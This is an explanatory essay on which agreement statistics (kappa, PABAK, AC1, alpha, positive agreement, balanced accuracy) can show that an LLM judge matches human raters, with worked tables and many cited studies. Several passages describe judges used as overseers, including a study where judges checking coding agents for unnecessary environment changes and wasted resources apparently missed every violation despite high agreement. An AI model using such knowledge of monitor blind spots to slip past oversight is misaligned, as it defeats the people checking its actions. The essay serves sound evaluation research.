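# Which agreement statistics can show that an automated evaluator is as good as human raters?

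## What does "as good as humans" claim?

An automated evaluator, often called a judge, is a model that gives the labels, scores or preferences a human rater would otherwise give. Most judges today are large language models, which a developer prompts with an answer and grading criteria to get a verdict. Researchers use judges to grade exam answers, compare chatbots, check clinical summaries and flag harmful behaviour, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. Some judges act as overseers, whose verdicts determine whether an output or action goes through or is sent to a person for review. People usually justify using a judge by reporting how well it agrees with human raters. Yet Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no standard procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators. One difficulty is that "as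 good as humans" has several meanings, and each needs different evidence.

WisBusiness' *UW Health* (2026), a press release from a Wisconsin hospital system, makes a typical claim. Language models there summarize patient records for clinicians, and a second model grades the summaries on a nine-item scorecard that includes accuracy, completeness and stigmatizing language. According to the release, the best grading model agreed with physicians "about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other". UW Health already monitors its summaries this way, and any other health system can adopt the tool for free.

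The claim rests on *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested judges on 40 summaries that physicians had already scored. For each scorecard item, the team compared the median score of seven physicians with the median of seven runs of one judge. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items, was 0.818. The physicians' own coefficient was 0.867, but that figure came from the scorecard's original validation, not from these 40 summaries alone. The team also substituted the judge for each physician in turn, and then added it as an eighth rater. Neither change moved the panel's coefficient significantly.

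In this study, the medians help show whether the judge resembles a panel, and the swaps help show whether it can replace one member. Neither shows whether the highly rated summaries were accurate.

### Four readings

The claim could mean that the judge is right as often as a human. To show this, researchers need correct verdicts established independently of the judge and the human raters, say from a worked solution or from an error that a researcher planted in the text. They can then count the mistakes that the judge and the raters make against those verdicts. Agreement between judge and human cannot replace this step, because we can't tell from a disagreement who erred, and when the two agree, both may have missed the same thing.

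A more modest claim is that the judge can replace one rater in a panel. To test this, researchers compare one human with the remaining raters and check whether the judge does about as well. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a similar design. Three chief physicians marked which criteria each of 159 model responses met, and each physician was scored against the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The judge was accepted if its score was no lower than the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' mean. The second condition is generous because a small sample gives a wide interval, which is more likely to include the mean. Meeting either condition would only place the judge among individual physicians, some of whom are better raters than others.

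Equality with a whole panel is harder to show. Pooling several raters cancels some of their individual quirks, so a panel's verdict is usually steadier than one person's. The natural test is to have two panels of the same size rate the same items, then check whether the judge matches the first panel as closely as the second panel does. Few studies have the budget for a second panel. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert gets easier as more experts are added, so it is weak evidence that a judge is as good as the panel.

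In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) audited six open-weight models on German clinical texts, then replaced the expert panel with one well-aligned judge for each type of task. This changed 57.2% of score categories and 41.7% of the winners in pairwise comparisons, and the judges missed 10% of the major or critical errors that clinicians had marked. Some of the changes in scores and winners would also occur if one group of experts replaced another, but the audit had no second panel to measure how many.

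Finally, the claim may be that the judge leads to the same conclusions as human raters. Someone choosing between two chatbots mostly wants to know which is better, and can tolerate wrong verdicts on single answers if the errors cancel out. Testing this claim means checking whether human and judge scores produce the same ranking of systems, or the same differences between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) measured behavioural traits of language models and found correlations between human and judge ratings on single responses ranging from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging the ratings for each of the 25 models raised agreement substantially, although it stayed poor for deference.

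The same thing happened in the German audit. The expert panel preferred human-written discharge summaries in 84.6% of comparisons and machine-written ones in 7.4%, with ties in the rest. The judge preferred the human-written summaries in 66.3% and the machine-written ones in 33.7%. Both favoured the human-written summaries overall, even though the winner differed in two in five comparisons. But the lead was about 77 points with the panel and about 33 with the judge, so a hospital that wanted to know how large the lead was would get very different answers.

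These readings are not successively stricter versions of the same claim. A judge can rank systems correctly and still misjudge many individual items. A judge that is right more often than any human will disagree with the humans where they are wrong, so it may fail a replacement test.

### Kinds of verdict and kinds of reference

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual forms of a verdict: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from several options. Measuring agreement requires distinguishing only three kinds of data.

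When the labels are categories, one can count how often they match. For instance, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge matched a physician reference 93.1% of the time when sorting answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories.

In pairwise comparisons, raters choose the better of two outputs, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that their automated grader agreed with experts on 66% of comparisons, while experts agreed with each other on 71%. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

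Numerical scores also require a decision about how close two scores must be to count as agreeing. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), 40% of judge–human pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 46.7% of human–human pairs. The researchers warn against reading these figures as exact agreement.

A judge that agrees with experts on one kind of data may not agree with them on another. Pakull's team measured agreement between judges and expert consensus with a chance-corrected coefficient, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected under a model of chance. Judges scored 0.52 to 0.88 when they looked for errors, but 0.20 to 0.50 when they compared pairs of summaries. The two tasks also used different texts, so the change of task may not explain the whole gap.

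The other choice is the reference label that the judge is compared with. It can be one human's verdict, a majority vote or other pooling of several humans' verdicts, or verified truth. This choice can change whether the judge appears to do better than the humans. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people checked an automated grader on a random sample of answers. The grader agreed with the first person on 92.9% of answers and with the second on 90.6%, while the two people agreed with each other on 92.7%. The grader therefore beats human–human agreement only when the first person is the reference. Each percentage is based on fewer than a hundred answers, so the gap between the grader's two scores is about two answers.

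A subtler problem arises when the judge and the human raters are compared with different references. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) pooled labels from five experts and compared the judge with the pool. The judge's Cohen's kappa (a common chance-corrected coefficient) was 0.77 for whether a model had merely recalled a known law. Pairs of experts had kappas between 0.62 and 0.88, and the researchers called the two results comparable. But the judge was compared with a pooled label, which removes some of the individual noise, while each expert was compared with another individual. A like-for-like comparison would compare each expert with the pool of the other four. Even a unanimous pool can be wrong, since five experts can share a mistake.

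### One table for a judge and a human

Suppose a judge and a human each read the same 100 answers and label every one "faulty" or "sound".

| | Human: faulty | Human: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: faulty** | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| **Judge: sound** | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two labels match: 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88%.

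Prevalence is the share of items that belong to a category, either in truth or according to the reference labels. The human is the reference here and found 20 faulty answers, so the prevalence of faults is 20%.

Marginal bias is the difference in how often two raters use a category. The judge called 24 answers faulty and the human 20, a bias of four percentage points. Two raters with zero bias can still disagree, because each can call 20 answers faulty but choose different ones.

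Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the judge flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Observed agreement treats the two raters alike, but sensitivity and specificity take the human's labels as the truth. Some of the judge's eight "false alarms" may therefore be real faults that the human missed.

If the prevalence is still 20% but all 12 disagreements are faults that the human found and the judge missed, the judge flags only 8 of the 20 faulty answers. Both raters consider the other 80 answers sound. Observed agreement is still 88%, but sensitivity drops to 40% and specificity rises to 100%. The two judges therefore differ greatly as overseers that have to catch dangerous outputs, even though their observed agreement is the same.

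In the German audit, the judge that caught the most errors in patient letters (sensitivity 0.90) also had the lowest chance-corrected agreement on that task, because it raised many false alarms. A team choosing an error detector by agreement alone would have ranked that judge last.

### Agreement, correlation, reliability and validity

Suppose a human marks five essays 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge that is always one point harsher marks them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation between the two sets of marks is exactly 1, the highest possible value, even though the two never give the same mark. Agreement means that the marks are equal, but correlation measures only whether they rise and fall together. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats correlation as a sign of association and not of agreement.

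Whether the missing point matters depends on the claim. The judge ranks the essays in the same order as the human, so the two agree on which essay is best. But if the pass mark is 3, the human passes four essays and the judge passes two.

The Wisconsin judge erred in the other direction, towards leniency. Croxford and colleagues found that its scores typically equalled the physicians' or exceeded them by one point on a five-point scale. They used the "consistency" type of intraclass correlation, which ignores a constant difference between raters and would equal 1 for the five essays above. They reported score differences separately, with a median of zero. A reader needs both numbers to notice the leniency.

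Measurements are reliable if they agree when repeated, either by the same rater on another day or by a second rater, and valid if they measure what they are meant to. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but not valid. The reporter 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, describes a Cambridge-led study in which three frontier models marked 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. The marks hardly changed when the researchers submitted the same essay at different times, but they matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time. The models marked strong essays down and weak ones up, and they rewarded length, a wide vocabulary and complex sentences.

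*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal analysis. Three automated judges agreed with each other on comprehensiveness far more than three human annotators did. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient for any number of raters, was 0.41 for the judges and 0.09 for the humans. But each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the judges share their own way of scoring. That is plausible, but the average of three people who barely agree is an unreliable standard, so the weak correlations may be due as much to the humans as to the judges.

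Human agreement has the same limitation. Similar scores from seven physicians show that they apply the scorecard consistently, but all seven could still overlook the same omission in a summary.

### What researchers usually report

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the common ways of validating a judge: correlation with human ratings, rank correlation between systems, agreement with pairwise preferences, and agreement with pooled human labels. In their healthcare review, Li and colleagues found agreement rates from 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies (median 0.83). Ten studies reported Cohen's kappa, from 0.59 to 0.88 (median 0.78), and 13 reported correlations, from 0.40 to 0.94 (median 0.69).

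Many researchers compare the judge's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, for example, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Some researchers also divide one number by the other. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports 96.2% agreement between judge and humans and 99.8% between humans, and presents the judge as reaching 96.4% of the human level. But the judge disagreed with humans 3.8% of the time, while humans disagreed with each other 0.2% of the time, so the judge differed from a human about nineteen times as often as another human did.

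## Why can high agreement come with a low kappa?

Two raters can agree on almost every case but on none of the cases they are looking for. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of two radiologists who read the same 200 X-rays. Each calls five of them abnormal, but none of the five are the same. They therefore agree on 190 X-rays, or 95%, all of which they both call normal. Their Cohen's kappa is −0.03, slightly worse than chance, so here kappa shows a problem that can't be seen from observed agreement.

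But kappa can also be low for raters who seem competent. Statisticians have argued since the 1970s over whether this is a flaw in kappa or a result of the data. The dispute matters for automated evaluators because many of them are used to detect rare things, such as dangerous outputs, and kappa is hardest to interpret when one category is rare.

### Cohen's formula and its model of chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960. To see how it works, take the earlier table in which a judge and a human labelled 100 answers "faulty" or "sound" and matched on 88. The judge called 24% of the answers faulty and the human 20%. If their labels had nothing to do with each other, both would say "faulty" on 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of answers and "sound" on 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%. The expected agreement is the sum, 65.6%. With Po for observed and Pe for expected agreement, the formula is

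κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

which here gives (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) = 0.65. There were 34.4 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, and the two raters covered 22.4 of them. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means exactly the agreement that chance predicts, and a negative value means less.

Kappa also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The judge and the human disagreed on 12% of answers, against an expected 34.4%. This form makes the paradoxes easier to follow because it shows that the same 12% gives a lower kappa when the expected disagreement is smaller.

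*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee et al., 1999) explains that Cohen's model of chance agreement takes each rater's label frequencies as observed, lets them differ between raters, and assumes that the two sets of labels are statistically independent. If the judge's 24 "faulty" and 76 "sound" labels were written on cards, shuffled, and dealt out at random to the 100 answers, the expected agreement would be the average proportion of cards that matched the human's labels. The calculation is the same whether the judge gave 76 "sound" labels by guessing or because it noticed that most of the answers were sound.

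### The two paradoxes

Feinstein and Cicchetti described two results they considered paradoxical in *High agreement but low kappa* (1990). Hertzberg, Xu and Haber reprint the tables from that paper in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* (2006). In each table, two raters, A and B, rate 100 items "yes" or "no".

| | Both "yes" | Only B "yes" | Only A "yes" | Both "no" | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
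|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Balanced labels** | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| **Skewed labels** | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |
| **Similar "yes" rates** | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
| **Different "yes" rates** | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 46% | 0.26 |

The first paradox is that skewed prevalence can lower kappa even when raters agree just as often. In both examples here, raters A and B disagree on 15 of 100 items. With balanced labels, A says "yes" to 46 items and B to 49, so expected agreement is 0.46 × 0.49 + 0.54 × 0.51, or about 50%. With skewed labels, A says "yes" to 85 and B to 90, and expected agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78%. The number of disagreements expected by chance therefore falls from about 50 to 22, and kappa drops from 0.70 to 0.32.

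The "no" labels help explain the drop. With balanced labels, both raters say "no" to 45 of the 60 items that at least one of them labels "no". With skewed labels, they agree on only five of 20 such items. The raters with skewed labels therefore agree well on the common label but badly on the rare one.

The second paradox is that marginal bias, a difference in how often two raters say "yes", can raise kappa. In both of the last two tables, B says "yes" to 60 items and the raters agree on 60% of items. A says "yes" to 70 items in one table and 30 in the other. Kappa is twice as high in the table where A says "yes" to 30, because raters whose "yes" rates differ more would agree less often by chance. The same 60% agreement is therefore further above the level expected by chance.

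Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, consider this the opposite of what a good coefficient should do. But kappa's behavior here can be defended. Suppose that A is an automated judge and B is a human. In the table with similar rates, the judge says "yes" to 75% of the items that the human accepted and 62.5% of those that the human rejected, so its answer hardly depends on the human's. In the table with different rates, it says "yes" to 42% and 12.5%, respectively. That judge says "yes" far too rarely, but its labels follow the human's more closely. It would be bad for estimating how many items deserve a "yes" but somewhat better for ranking items by how likely they are to deserve one.

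Xie, in *Agree or Disagree?*, gives a version of the formula that separates the two effects. It uses a prevalence index, PI, which is the share of items that both raters call "yes" minus the share that both call "no", and a bias index, BI, which is the difference between the raters' "yes" rates:

κ = (2Po − 1 − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

Skewed labels lower kappa because they increase PI², which is subtracted from both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Bias raises kappa because it adds the same amount to both. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's example of bias, the balance of labels changes too, with PI falling from 0.30 to 0.10 as BI rises from 0.10 to 0.30. If only the bias had changed, kappa would have risen from 0.13 to 0.20, so about half of the actual increase comes from more balanced labels.

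### The same judge with rarer faults

We cannot tell from the prevalence tables whether kappa is defective, because the raters in the skewed table really are worse at the rare label. A cleaner test is to hold the judge fixed and change only the items. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity has 95% observed agreement with the truth at any prevalence.

| Prevalence of faults | Kappa against the truth | Kappa against an equally accurate human | Share of flags that are correct |
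|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.61 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 16% |

At 1% prevalence, 10,000 answers contain 100 faulty ones. The judge catches 95 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 sound answers, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 flags are correct, so a person who has to review them now wastes about five checks out of six, even though the judge has not changed.

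The third column matters because most studies compare a judge with people, who also make mistakes. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015) calculate a kappa of 0.14 for two such raters in the 1% case, in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*. They assume that the raters err independently given an item's true state. If the judge and the human are misled by the same answers, their kappa will be higher, even though neither is more accurate.

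### Is kappa defective, or is the task harder?

Critics of kappa mostly object to its model of chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls this an "always guess" model, because it treats every label as a possible guess. If two experts call most cases positive because most cases are positive, their skill raises the agreement expected by chance and is not credited to them. The statistician Kilem Gwet makes a similar objection, according to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023). Hertzberg and colleagues add that two people who look at the same X-ray cannot be statistically independent, since the X-ray influences them both.

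These objections are right about how raters behave, and they count against reading expected agreement as an estimate of how many matches were lucky. They count for less if expected agreement is only a baseline, the score two raters would get if their labels carried no information about individual items, because a baseline need not describe what raters really do. A skewed sample makes each mistake lower kappa more, but it doesn't lower kappa by itself. Two raters who make no mistakes get a kappa of 1 even if only one item in a thousand is faulty.

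*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* contrasts Gwet's view with a 2002 remark by Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who defend kappa on the grounds that high reliability is hard to achieve for any measure when the subjects are very alike. The fixed judge supports their point. To get back to a kappa of about 0.90 at 1% prevalence, it would have to cut its false alarms from 495 to about 16 in 10,000 answers, which requires a specificity of 99.8%. Finding a rare fault without raising too many false alarms is harder than finding a common one, and a kappa of 0.26 fairly describes how well the judge does it.

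Werner Vach's defence of kappa (2005), which Xie summarizes, goes further by separating the effect of how often raters use a label from the effect of how often the condition truly occurs. Vach argues that kappa is meant to adjust for label frequencies and that the effect of true prevalence is negligible. The fixed judge's kappa falls by only 0.05 as prevalence drops from 50% to 20%, but by 0.37 as it drops from 5% to 1%. Vach's argument therefore holds for common faults but not for the rare ones that overseers usually look for.

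The premise that a rater's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes may also be wrong. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, points out that the complaints about base rates assume one highly specific model of how raters decide. A human who sees a fault once a month may become less alert to it. An automated judge with a fixed prompt does not have this problem, but the faults in real use may be subtler than those in a test set, which would lower its sensitivity too.

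I think both sides of this dispute are partly right, but the evidence supports the view that kappa describes a judge together with a set of items. People misinterpret it when they treat it as a property of the judge alone.

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* argues that kappa is a relative measure, while clinicians have an absolute question, which is whether a colleague would give the same diagnosis.

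Kappa therefore depends heavily on how common the condition is in the sample. Erdmann and colleagues discuss a study in *The Lancet* in which four physicians examined 24 patients, most of them with respiratory disorders, and reached a kappa of 0.50 for one chest sign. A sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 93% and a prevalence of 10% would produce that value. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a prevalence of 1%, kappa would be 0.10. Some textbooks and papers recommend balanced samples for agreement studies, and Erdmann and colleagues reject the advice for this reason. If a developer tests an automated judge on a set in which half the actions are violations, the resulting kappa will not apply where only one action in a hundred is a violation.

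Even on the right sample, the judge with the higher kappa can be the wrong choice. Suppose a second judge has 99% specificity but only 50% sensitivity. In 10,000 answers with 100 faults, it raises 99 false alarms and misses 50 faults. Its kappa is 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the judge that misses five. Most disagreements are false alarms because there are 99 sound answers for every faulty one. A team that worries more about missed faults than wasted checks should prefer the judge with the lower kappa.

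### Near-zero kappas in recent studies

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had two people check 100 moral dilemmas that a model had rewritten. The two agreed 98% of the time on whether the rewrite had changed the intended feature, but their kappa was 0.00. One had said "yes" to all 100 and the other to 98. The agreement expected by chance is then 1.00 × 0.98 + 0 × 0.02 = 98%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Expected and observed agreement are equal whenever one rater gives every item the same label, however often the other rater matches it.

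Two other rows of their results show how much kappa can depend on one item. For both "semantic coherence" and "overall pass", one person approved 99 rewrites and the other approved 95, but kappa was 0.32 for coherence and −0.02 for overall pass. The percentages imply that kappa differed only because the second person also rejected the one rewrite that the first person rejected for coherence, but not the one that the first person rejected for overall pass.

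Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the low kappas to extreme base rates. This explanation is reasonable for most of the rows, but not for "unintended changes", where agreement was 75% and kappa was −0.04. One person marked 19 rewrites and the other marked eight, which implies that they agreed on only one of the 26 rewrites that either marked. The low kappa in this row reflects a real failure to apply the criterion in the same way.

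A more serious case involves judges that look for violations by coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, 2026) compared judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 agent runs. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge they chose, agreed with the majority on 92.5% of runs about whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its environment, but the kappa was −0.01. It agreed on 93.5% of runs about whether the agent had wasted resources, with a kappa of −0.02. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 98% of runs for both questions, with a kappa of −0.01 for each.

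Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations, which pushes expected agreement close to 1. This explains how such high agreement can go with such low kappas, but it doesn't show that the judges can detect violations. If both statistics cover the same 200 runs, each judge missed every violation of these two kinds that the human majority found, because even one shared flag would have made kappa positive. A program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the majority more often than Gemini did. Claude disagreed with the majority on only four runs for each kind of violation, and at least one of the four was a false alarm, since a judge that flags nothing has a kappa of exactly zero. The majority therefore found at most three violations of each kind. That is too few to estimate sensitivity, but the sample contains no evidence that the judges can detect either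 kind.

Sometimes a low kappa means only that the sample varied too little to test the raters. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored models on a list of attributes. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 both times. When raters give every item the same label, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined; van Nuenen and Sachdeva left the cell blank in that case. The geospatial paper also reported Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently. But no coefficient can show whether these raters would have noticed an unusual model, because the sample contained almost none.

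*Code as a Weapon* (2026) shows the effect in one judging exercise. On four datasets where nearly all items had the same label, average agreement between judges ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was near zero. On three datasets with mixed labels, kappa ranged from substantial to almost perfect. The near-zero values are therefore weak evidence that the judges are unreliable, though the high agreement is equally weak evidence that they can be trusted with the rare label.

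### Maximum kappa

Raters who use a label at different rates cannot agree on everything, so their maximum kappa is below 1. This maximum is the kappa they would get if their labels overlapped as much as their label frequencies allow. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains that in a two-by-two table, this happens when either the false positives or the false negatives are zero.

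In Feinstein and Cicchetti's table with similar "yes" rates, A and B can share at most 60 "yes" labels and 30 "no" labels, which would give 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.78. With different rates, they can share at most 30 "yes" labels and 40 "no" labels, for a kappa of 0.44. Bias therefore raised their actual kappa but lowered their highest possible kappa. For the two people who approved 99 and 95 rewrites, the maximum kappa was 0.32, which they reached on coherence. When one person approved everything, the maximum was zero.

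Cohen himself suggested dividing kappa by its maximum, but *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which compared agreement coefficients on a million tables, found that this correction made kappa a worse estimator overall. It can also make a poor judge look excellent. At 1% prevalence, the fixed judge flags 5.9% of answers, so its kappa cannot exceed 0.28. Dividing its kappa of 0.26 by 0.28 gives about 0.95, although five out of six of its flags are wrong. The maximum is low because the judge raises so many false alarms, so dividing by it removes that error from the score. It is safer to report the maximum next to kappa and observed agreement, as Flight and Julious (2015) recommend in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*.

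### Why verbal bands make a poor pass mark

Many researchers describe kappa in words using Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. Values below zero are "poor", 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and 0.81 or above is "almost perfect". For example, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared failure stages for models from two providers in 7,763 cases and found 95.1% agreement, against 93.0% expected by chance. The kappa was 0.29, or "fair", and the paper calls this "more honest" than the raw percentage.

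The bands used to label kappa values as "fair" or "poor" have no agreed basis. Xie compares three published scales, and a kappa of 0.35 is "fair" on two of them and "poor" on the third. Xie also cites the statistician John Ludbrook, who wrote that Landis and Koch's scale has "no sound theoretical basis".

The same performance can fall in almost any band, so better cut-offs would not solve the problem. The fixed judge is rated "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence and "fair" at 1%. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but their kappa was 0.18, or "slight", because they had said "yes" to almost every eye. Rebalancing the labels while keeping the 53 agreements raised it to 0.77, or "substantial". For the same reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological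 studies* warns against comparing kappas across studies. The kappas in Li and colleagues' healthcare review therefore do not show which judge was best.

*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, points out that how high kappa should be depends on how people will use the labels. For an overseer, a team can use this to set limits on the share of violations it may miss and on the number of false alarms, given what reviewers can handle. If the aim is to match human raters, the kappa between two humans on the same items is a better target than a verbal band such as "substantial", because prevalence then affects both the human-human kappa and the evaluator's.

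## Do other coefficients repair kappa?

Researchers who expect kappa to mislead them on imbalanced data often switch to another coefficient, but researchers disagree about which coefficient suits such data. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), which tested judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis, chose Cohen's kappa over another measure because the labels were imbalanced. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which tested how well models pick out relevant papers, rejected kappa for the same reason. Neither choice suits every purpose, because a coefficient can be a good measure of how consistently raters label items and still be a poor guide to which judge catches the harmful ones.

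### Other models of chance

Three of the main alternatives keep kappa's form, (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), and change only the agreement expected by chance.

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives its formula as 2Po − 1. Xie's version of kappa reduces to the same formula when the prevalence and bias indices are both zero. PABAK treats chance agreement as if two people chose labels by tossing coins. They would match on half the items on average, so Pe is 0.5 whatever labels the real raters used.

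With two categories, PABAK equals the coefficient S, which dates from 1954. For k categories, S sets chance agreement at 1/k, as James explains. Oddly, adding categories that nobody uses therefore raises S. Raters who agree on 80% of items have an S of 0.60 if the form has two categories, but 0.75 if it has three more that are never used.

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, defines the coefficient AC1 with a different chance term:

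Pe = 2P(1 − P)

Here P is the share of items that the two raters call positive, averaged over both. The formula can be written as 0.5 × 4P(1 − P), where 0.5 is the probability that two random guesses match and 4P(1 − P) estimates how often the raters guess. That estimate is 1 when the labels split evenly and falls towards 0 as one label becomes more common. Expected agreement therefore never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes. The formula assumes that raters who give nearly everything the same label are seldom guessing.

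Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from the pooled labels of all raters. For two raters and two categories, De is almost exactly 2P(1 − P), which AC1 uses as its expected *agreement*. The two coefficients therefore move in opposite directions as labels concentrate in one category.

Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with ordered or numerical scales, but it doesn't solve the prevalence problem. James calls it equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters and unordered categories. More exactly, the two coefficients coincide in large samples when the two raters use each label at the same rate, and they stay close when those rates differ slightly.

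### Separate figures for each label

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own answer to the paradoxes, also from 1990, was to stop looking for a single number. Suppose that both raters call *a* items positive and *d* items negative, and that they disagree on *b* + *c* items. Then

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Positive agreement is the probability that, if we pick one of the two raters' positive labels at random, the other rater also called that item positive. It doesn't correct for chance agreement, and its value is the same whichever rater we treat as the reference. In machine learning, it is better known as the F1 score.

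In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does depend on the reference. Youden's J, an older statistic from diagnostic testing, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two measures contain the same information. A judge that guesses at random has an expected J of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, however rare the positives are.

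### A judge that never flags anything

Suppose two judges label 10,000 answers, and we know which 100 are harmful. One judge never flags anything. The other, from the previous section, has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, so it catches 95 harmful answers, misses five and raises 495 false alarms.

The silent judge flags 0% of answers and the true rate is 1%, so P, the mean of the two rates, is 0.005. The working judge flags 5.9%, so its P is (0.059 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.0345.

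| | Never flags | 95% sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 9,900 / 10,000 = 0.99 | (95 + 9,405) / 10,000 = 0.95 |
| **PABAK** | 2 × 0.99 − 1 = 0.98 | 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90 |
| **AC1: expected agreement** | 2 × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.00995 | 2 × 0.0345 × 0.9655 = 0.0666 |
| **AC1** | (0.99 − 0.00995) / (1 − 0.00995) = 0.99 | (0.95 − 0.0666) / (1 − 0.0666) = 0.95 |
| **Kappa: expected agreement** | 0 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.059 × 0.01 + 0.941 × 0.99 = 0.932 |
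| **Kappa** | (0.99 − 0.99) / (1 − 0.99) = 0 | (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932) = 0.26 |
| **Alpha** | 1 − 0.01 / 0.00995 = −0.005 | 1 − 0.05 / 0.0666 = 0.25 |
| **Positive agreement** | 0 / (0 + 100) = 0 | 190 / (190 + 500) = 0.28 |
| **Negative agreement** | 19,800 / (19,800 + 100) = 0.995 | 18,810 / (18,810 + 500) = 0.97 |
| **Balanced accuracy** | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.50 | (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95 |

PABAK and AC1 both rank the silent judge, which flags nothing, above the working judge. For PABAK this is unavoidable, because it is observed agreement on a different scale and so ranks judges of the same items by how few errors they make. The silent judge makes 100 errors and the working judge makes 500. To get a higher PABAK than the silent judge, a judge that catches 95 of the 100 harmful answers would have to raise fewer than 95 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless ones.

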